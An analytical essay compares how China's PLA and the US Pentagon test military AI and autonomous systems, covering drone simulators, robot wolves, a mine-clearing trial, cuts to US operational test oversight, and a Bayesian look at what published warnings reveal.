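PLA fighter pilots are already practising in simulators with drones that their units may not have. In December 2025 *PLA Daily* described a Central Theater pilot who fought alongside computer-generated wingmen, and by November 2026 a Southern Theater brigade was using a similar system, with scenarios that include waves of targets and electronic interference. Pilots can pick up a simulator's errors, just as software does. If the real drone loses its link on one flight in ten and the simulated one never does, the pilot will learn to rely on the drone too much.

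The robot wolves went from display to drills much faster. Their maker showed them at the Zhuhai airshow in November 2024. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, reports that by August 2026 state television was showing them in landing drills with rifles and rocket launchers. They run up the beach ahead of the infantry while soldiers steer them from the rear by remote terminal. HK01 also mentions voice and gesture commands.

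This speed is less alarming than it looks, because a soldier who aims the rifle through a camera is doing the target recognition, which leaves the software less to get wrong. The weak point is the radio link on a beach where the enemy is jamming signals. The reports do not describe what an armed wolf does when it loses contact, and a trial would need to establish that first.

Reuters reviewed more than 100 tenders, studies, patents and official publications and found no evidence that the PLA had deployed armed humanoid robots, Deutsche Welle reported in September 2026. Humanoid robots use a lot of power and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. A 2025 study from a National University of Defense Technology test centre predicted that robots would be able to clear buildings alongside infantry within five to ten years.

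Deutsche Welle also quotes the most explicit rule on firing in any of these accounts, from a *PLA Daily* article of July 2025. The article suggested that a humanoid which finds a living enemy should either get human approval before firing, or give a warning and fire if the warning fails, which would require no human involvement. The proposal is for a weapon that is not in service, and no similar rule has come to light for the wolves, the Atlas swarm or the VU-T10.

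### A mine-clearing trial

*PLA Daily* sometimes describes a trial in detail. On 20 April 2026 it reported on a deputy brigade commander in the 82nd Group Army testing uncrewed mine-clearing equipment. Takshashila's *Clean, Intelligent and Information-Based*, by analysts at an Indian policy institute, summarises the report. The equipment communicated badly in complex terrain and coordinated poorly with the crewed vehicles accompanying it. The ground was covered in barbed wire, concrete obstacles and trenches. A technician from the manufacturer, who had expected flat ground, grew anxious and asked the officer to "ease up". The officer refused, arguing that lower standards would waste money and could get soldiers killed.

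The reporter also mentioned inspectors whom the authorities had punished for dining lavishly with factory staff and overlooking substandard equipment. Takshashila's analysts infer that the PLA has probably fielded equipment that fell short of combat standards. This is reasonable, since the authorities would be unlikely to punish inspectors for overlooking bad equipment unless some of it had got through.

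The story supports both sides of the argument about Chinese testing. An operational brigade tried the equipment on hard ground, found faults and refused to ignore them. But the technician had expected an easy course, and suppliers usually learn to expect that from earlier trials. The article is also a moral tale about an honest officer, so it can't show how many others would have agreed to the request. It leaves out whether the equipment went back to the factory.

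Brigades also run their own experiments. The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) describes units trying out counter-drone measures and analysts' concerns about duplicated effort. Duplication wastes money, and it also yields weaker evidence if brigades don't pool their results. Suppose five brigades each test the same jammer 60 times without a failure. Each could conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 5%, while the pooled 300 trials would show that it is probably below 1%.

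### Why troops may not trust their equipment

*PLA Daily* published an unusually frank article about new weapons, including uncrewed and intelligent ones, on 18 May 2026, according to Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng*. The South China Morning Post's account, in The Star's *Can PLA training catch up with China’s rapid weapon development?*, says the writer saw limited trust in the systems and weak coordination between operators and technology in some units. The writer did not name those units or estimate how many there were, but warned that these problems might keep advanced equipment from delivering its advantages and even lead to defeat.

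Troops may distrust a system because they lack practice with it or because it is unreliable. Suppose a drone's software correctly tells launchers from lorries 95 times in 100 in every kind of terrain, but its crew has seen it run only twice. They lose time checking every result by eye, and more practice would fix this. Now suppose the software is right 95 times in 100 on the maker's open range but only 60 times in 100 in woodland, where the crew has used it. Their distrust is justified, and persuading them to rely on the software would make them worse at their job. The people at fault are those who accepted it after trials on open ground.

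The two crews look the same from outside, but comparing crews with different amounts of experience would show whether training or testing is the problem. Crews with 100 hours on the system should trust it more than crews with ten if the problem is training, and less, at least in the woods, if the problem is testing. The account of the article includes no such comparison.

The *PLA Daily* writer blames the units. Some had not worked hard enough at integrating people and equipment or at developing specialists, and some had not studied the technical principles of their equipment. Others treated new systems as "treasured assets" and kept them locked away. The writer therefore says commanders should improve their scientific knowledge, use the equipment boldly and train for complex, high-intensity conditions. The writer is not reported to have criticized the manufacturers or the officials who approved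 the equipment.

Keeping drones in locked storerooms does point to a training problem, since troops can't learn to trust drones they don't use. But a commander may also lock up a drone because it breaks easily and he will have to explain the loss. Contributors may find it safer to criticise unnamed units than Chinese weapons, although the April article shows that editors will print an equipment fault when an officer has caught it. Using drones boldly would help in either case, provided crews can report what goes wrong, and would produce some of the data that Chinese engineers lack.

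Three weeks later the same newspaper warned of the opposite danger, that staff may trust a flattering model too much. Both warnings can be right, since they may apply to different units or different software. An army needs its crews to trust a system according to how often it is right, which they can learn only from honest test results.

Later articles still hold the troops responsible. On 1 December 2026 PLA Daily published Zhang Xicheng's argument that issuing equipment is not the same as being ready to fight. In some drills, he wrote, the registers were in order and the storehouse was full, but supporting equipment was missing when the alarm came. A few units longed for new equipment but did not understand it when it arrived and could not fix it when it broke. He also warned that a missile may be a dud in war if its quality checks are a formality. Zhang makes decision-making departments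 responsible for developing and distributing weapons, and officers and soldiers responsible for keeping them ready, but he gives units no way to send back a bad design.

Some units have started with uses that need less trust, such as helping casualties. A stretcher robot getting stuck is a serious failure, but it carries no risk of mistaken fire. In October 2026 PLA Daily reported that a military hospital had used uncrewed equipment in field training to help casualties in an area where shelling kept ambulances away.

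### Xi's instruction of July 2026

On 30 July 2026 Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to increase the military use of uncrewed intelligent technologies and gradually build an "intelligent military system". He also called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), and urged the PLA to meet its goals for its centenary in 2027.

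Foreign reports made the order sound more urgent. *Xi Jinping insta al Ejército chino a acelerar el uso militar*, from the Spanish news agency EFE, says Xi urged the army to accelerate. Xinhua's Chinese text has 加强 ("strengthen"), where Xi's 2017 report had 加快 ("speed up"). The difference is small, since the party's October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan do ask for faster integration of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, but the July text does not order the army to field AI at any cost.

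The English text also overstates the part about testing. Xi's words were 搞好实战化检验评估, roughly "do a good job of inspection and evaluation under realistic combat conditions", and the translator added "rigorous". The phrase comes between mentions of integrating combat capabilities and training for war, so it may refer to judging whether whole units can fight. Xi did not use 试验鉴定, the usual term for equipment trials. He also wanted better supervision of major projects to guarantee their quality and honesty, which covers the kind of pressure the technician put on the deputy brigade commander.

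Even on the narrower reading, this is better evidence than most calls for caution, because the person who commands the PLA was addressing his own side. But it sets no standard, and with the centenary a year away, a unit has good reason to get its new drones into an exercise and less reason to keep them on the range.

### What outsiders cannot see

According to a study published in June 2026 by the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, the 9th Aviation Brigade in the Eastern Theater Command helped to test new methods for the J-20, including coordinated penetration of enemy defences. UA.News took its date for the first teaming tests from this study, which is separate from the Pentagon's formal annual assessment of Chinese military power. The study places an operational brigade in the trials, but that doesn't show how often the drones did what the pilots asked.

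Chinese accounts have the same gap. None of the reports on the swarms, the robot wolves or the mine-clearing equipment gives an error rate, a number of trials or a pass mark. The Pentagon's operational testing office sends Congress an annual, partly public report that describes the shortcomings of named American weapons. The PLA has no known public equivalent. Its testing regulation is unpublished, and its requests to companies come too early in the process to show what happens at the end.

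Wang and colleagues suggest watching PLA exercises and the fielding of uncrewed systems for signs of how much data the PLA is collecting. Some observations would also say something about the standard it applies:

- The mine-clearing equipment reappears in a modified form, or a later report says that the brigade rejected it. If it turns up unchanged in several brigades within months, the trial probably had little effect.
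- An exercise report describes an uncrewed system that failed because the opposing side jammed or deceived it, and explains what the unit changed afterwards.
- An operator recalls an armed drone or wolf after losing the main link, in conditions that the crew did not choose.
- A software update sends a system back for new trials before troops use it again.
- Crews describe the conditions in which they do not rely on their software. A crew can only know this if someone has measured it or let them find out.

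## Whether cautious writing predicts what an army fields

The PLA publishes warnings about military AI but almost nothing about how its weapons perform in trials, so outsiders cannot tell whether the warnings change what it fields. The United States offers a partial test of whether cautious writing predicts what an army fields, because its officials and military scholars also publish rules and warnings, and its auditors, legislators and reporters reveal much more about what the Pentagon then does.

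### American rules on paper

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted ethical principles saying that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Reliable AI needs testing for its defined uses throughout its life, and governable AI lets people detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, has more force because certain weapons need senior officials' approval to go ahead. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese analysis of American military AI, notes that the directive also requires hardware and software tests to make unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. It adds that the directive's best-known phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

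The Pentagon's 2023 rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a new working group, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense called itself a "transparent global leader" in responsible policy when it announced the new version, so the directive was partly a message to other governments, as China's position papers are. A Chinese analyst who had read only these documents in 2023 would probably have expected the Pentagon to keep testing thoroughly as AI spread.

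### Fewer people to check the tests

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of whether American weapons work in realistic combat and writes the annual report on their shortcomings. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of the best systems to troops. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the order would reduce the staff from 94 to 46, with civilians falling from 82 to about 30. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) cites a USNI News report that put the budget cut at 80%.

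Former senior officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* thought the cuts could speed up fielding but might remove independent oversight. A year later, Congress's auditors reported in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity. The office had 173 weapon programmes to oversee, which is fewer than two per person with a staff of 94 and nearly four with a staff of 46, counting administrators. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. Staff also feared that the armed services would use a faster purchasing route to avoid some tests.

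GAO did not report that any weapon had failed because of the cuts. The armed services run most of the trials themselves, so having fewer overseers may not reduce the number of trials. The staff who spoke to the auditors also had an interest in the size of their office, just as Chinese engineers who ask for test facilities have an interest in getting them. But if the office has fewer people to find faults, it may list fewer faults in its public reports, which would make American weapons look better than they are and distort any comparison between the two armies.

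### The strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War (2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins" he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend, but Hegseth did not define the word and may have meant agreement among the Pentagon's offices. He accepts more risk for the sake of speed on either reading, but the risk comes from the AI's own behaviour only if he meant the technical sense.

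His sentence about testing is ambiguous too. He told the department to "eliminate blockers to" a list that includes data sharing, contracting, and test and evaluation. Taken literally, this would make testing easier, perhaps by shortening the wait for a test range. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", as if testing were one of the obstacles.

The measures that follow fit the second reading better. Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The 2020 principles and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so the board could apparently waive the tests they require, but not the operational tests that Congress requires for major programmes.

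Hegseth also wants troops to have the latest commercial AI models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. Ten field trials a day for a month without a failure would show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Suppliers would have replaced the model several times before longer trials could show much more. Engineers can run thousands of automated checks on a language model in an afternoon, but those checks reveal little about how a tired staff will use its answers.

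The strategy's section on "Responsible AI" mentions neither testing nor the 2020 principles. It objects to ideological "tuning" of models and to suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use, and it orders benchmarks for model objectivity within 90 days. Such benchmarks could help with the fault *PLA Daily* described in June 2026 if they measured whether a model flatters its user, but Hegseth's concern was ideology.

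He did ask for one kind of testing, "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try AI and report problems within days. Chinese engineers who lack combat data have a similar reason to give new systems to troops early.

The strategy does not name China. Hegseth argues from a race against unnamed adversaries and never claims that they test less. American policy has therefore moved close to a conclusion that the commission on AI rejected in 2021, that the United States does not have time for slow testing, without relying on the assumption that China tests less.

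Later orders also favour speed but keep some checks. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon appears not to have published a new text by early December. Meanwhile, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions, while CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposed that the directive cover the software that selects targets as well as the weapons it commands, which would bring more systems under the testing rules. The same CSIS analysts also urged the Pentagon to experiment sooner because "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

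On 28 September Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days, and the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Interim approvals are available when tests point to low or manageable risk, so the order reduces the paperwork but keeps the tests. Two days later he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply robotic systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command's planners had near-term deadlines by 2 December, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

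### American warnings under the new policy

American authors kept publishing warnings after Hegseth signed the strategy. Eleven days later, Annett and Giordano (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that competition can reduce institutions' tolerance for "deep evaluation". Both work at the US National Defense University, which published the essay on its website.

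In March, Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* quoted a former senior military official who thought the pace of deployment might have left users without safeguards. An Anthropic official said the company had not validated its model for compiling target lists, but military planners, including some in the Middle East, were still using Anthropic's products. Fudan's analysts cite the Pentagon's AI chief, who said that another system, Palantir's Maven, supported strikes on 13,000 targets in Iran over 38 days, an average of one every four minutes. Neither account shows how often the software was wrong.

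For the 18 months after May 2025, the principles and the directive remained Pentagon policy and scholars kept warning, while the leadership cut oversight and demanded speed. The leadership did not need professional opinion to change first. This shows that cautious publications can continue after leaders change their priorities. It does not show that writing and practice are unrelated, because it is only one country's experience and the directive may have stopped weapons that the public never heard about.

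For China, this is a reason to give Xi Jinping's instructions and the terms of PLA contracts more weight than a large number of articles. The parallel is imperfect because an election brought in the new American leadership, whereas Xi has commanded the PLA since 2012. His policy may therefore be more consistent than American policy, either in following settled professional opinion or in disregarding it.

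### Why Chinese authors might write cautiously

A warning is better evidence about Chinese testing if its author would have had no reason to write it unless the problem was real. Chinese authors may have several motives, even within a single article.

Sincere professional worry best explains the technical detail. When an engineer complains that gunnery records are on paper, or that a net defeats a sensor, colleagues could check the claim. In *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview about his survey, Bresnick says the journals may be less censored than the mass media because the academics are writing for each other. PLA buyers have asked for software that deals with some of the same faults. None of this shows that the academics have influence, which Bresnick calls "completely unclear".

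Bresnick names six areas of difficulty: data, sensors, standards, testing, networks and communications. A bigger budget would help with all of them, so some engineers in the defence industry may exaggerate even real shortages to win funding. Money is a weaker explanation for lawyers' worries about weapons that nobody can stop, or for officers' insistence that commanders decide, because their remedies bring them little or no funding.

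Some of the caution in Chinese military writing comes from Western literature. Zhu Qichao and Long Kun's 自主武器如何变革未来战争 ("How autonomous weapons will change future war", 2019) reviews *Army of None* by the American analyst Paul Scharre. Zhu and Long, both from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, had helped to translate the book. Scharre is a former soldier who led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the American rules on autonomous weapons.

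Zhu and Long retell Scharre's examples in detail. In 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a friendly Tornado aircraft for a missile and shot it down, because its crew trusted the machine too much. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* trusted their automated system too little and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Scharre also describes the danger of a "flash war" between automated systems, which he compares to the sudden stock-market crashes that trading algorithms have caused. Zhu and Long relay his warning that an enemy can deceive neural networks, and his advice to keep a person in the system as a fail-safe.

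Zhu and Long did object to Scharre's term "rogue states", to his use of the Japanese name for disputed islands, and to his criticism of China and Russia. They judged the technical warnings separately from the politics, which suggests they took the warnings seriously. But the cases are American, and Zhu and Long could have written the same review whether Chinese trials were strict or lax. A year later Long co-wrote the article advising China to join arms-control talks while speeding up its own development of military AI.

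Borrowing from foreign writing cannot explain complaints about Chinese notebooks, Chinese datasets or missing Chinese standards. It matters more for articles that mention only foreign weapons. Ten articles that draw on one American book should also not count as ten separate judgements.

Diplomatic signalling is the most likely explanation for the defence ministry's statements, which address foreign audiences. It may also explain Fudan's article, which appeared in English, relies mostly on American and other Western sources, and criticises American practice. It is a poor explanation for the journal articles, because most of them are hard to find online. Bresnick also mentions press reports that Chinese officials did not seem to take AI risks very seriously in talks with Americans, and finds this believable because Beijing may not want to limit its own options. If the caution were mainly for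 foreigners, officials would probably express it most strongly in those talks.

Officers may also be defending their own authority, since software that plans and decides threatens their jobs and status. This motive fits *PLA Daily*'s repeated insistence that commanders make the final decision. In Zhu and Long's summary, Scharre raises the same issue, that autonomous weapons take life-and-death decisions away from military professionals. A Chinese officer could borrow that argument and also have a personal stake in it. The June 2026 article on flattering models fits this explanation less well, because its author admits that software can weaken a commander's judgement, which an officer protecting the profession would have little reason to point out.

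Authors write about testing because they are sincerely worried or want funding, and in either case they usually say that Chinese testing is inadequate. An officer defending the commander's authority has no need to mention testing.

### How far a warning should change one's mind

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that an army tests its AI thoroughly and that it does not. The analyst then learns that the army's officers publish warnings. If such warnings appear in 90% of armies that test thoroughly and in 80% of those that do not, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of thorough testing:

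(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 53%

The articles barely change the analyst's view, because careless armies also have worried engineers, ambitious laboratories and officers who read foreign books, and these can produce similar articles. The two percentages are invented, but the American record since 2025 is a reason to set the second one high.

The result depends mainly on how often such warnings appear in the writings of careless armies. If these armies usually censored them, so that only 30% published any, the probability would rise to 75%. Twenty-five independent signs, each as weak as the first, would also raise the probability, to about 95%, but articles that share editors or sources are not independent.

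The table compares the articles with other kinds of evidence an outsider might find. The probabilities are again invented, and those in the last three rows are low because a secretive army would hide most such events.

| Public evidence | Chance of seeing it if the army tests thoroughly | Chance if it does not | Probability of thorough testing after seeing it | After not seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
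| Cautious articles | 0.90 | 0.80 | 53% | 33% |
| A system's fielding delayed after failed trials | 0.30 | 0.15 | 67% | 45% |
| A published test standard for AI, with pass marks | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | 46% |
| A named system rejected because its software failed | 0.08 | 0.01 | 89% | 48% |

An analyst would have learned more from Chinese officers publishing nothing about these risks than from the articles they did publish. Their silence would have lowered the probability, from 50% to 33%, that the army is cautious about what it fields. A public rejection of a system would be the most informative event, but its absence means very little because the army would hide a rejection. Foreign analysts are mistaken when they take the lack of reported rejections as proof of lax testing.

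Delays, published standards and reported rejections can all mislead. A system may be late because its engine failed or the money ran out. An army can publish a standard and then waive it, as the Pentagon's board may do with American requirements. A rejection is harder to fake, because the army loses equipment and a supplier loses a contract, but a military newspaper might still invent or embellish one. The April 2026 mine-clearing trial came close to being a reported rejection, but its outcome is unknown.

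Published test results would be better evidence than any of these. A report that a drone misidentified 12 of 400 lorries under camouflage, for example, would give the size of the test, its conditions and the error rate. American testers have published some results of this kind, though their office now has fewer people to produce them.

### The best case on each side

Readers who think the writings refute the American assumption that China cared less about AI risks can point out that little evidence supported it. Bresnick says he asked people in government and industry why they believed it and never got a satisfactory answer. He found no official documents or authoritative scholarship to back up the claim that China was cutting corners.

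The writings show that Chinese specialists see the danger, which removes the most intuitive reason to think that China tests less than the United States. These specialists ask for standards and test facilities, and PLA buyers are paying for some of the remedies. A PLA that expects to fight the United States also has a strong reason to find faults in peacetime. Meanwhile, the United States has cut its own oversight, which lowers the standard that China has to match. On this view, anyone who still says that China tests less should produce evidence about Chinese trials.

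A defender of the assumption can accept that the authors are sincere and still cite their complaints about missing test standards as support. Bresnick's impression from the articles was that China was "really in the beginning stages" of working out how to test military AI systems, while the American military already spent a lot of time on testing.

On this view, having good engineers does not stop an army from hurrying. If American leaders could put speed first despite published principles, auditors and a critical press, Chinese leaders could do so more easily because they face less public scrutiny.

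Both cases rely on the same articles, which suggest that Chinese specialists care about testing and that the PLA was not yet testing well. The first case holds only if the PLA acted on the articles' complaints after 2022, and the second only if it did not. The writers' sincerity does not favor either case, because both assume it.

The second case also has to specify which American standard it uses. Most of the complaints date from 2020 to 2022, when the Pentagon's testing office had roughly twice the staff that Hegseth's order left it. They may support the claim that China tested less than the United States did then. Applying them to 2026 requires evidence that Chinese testing has not since caught up with an American system that now has weaker oversight.
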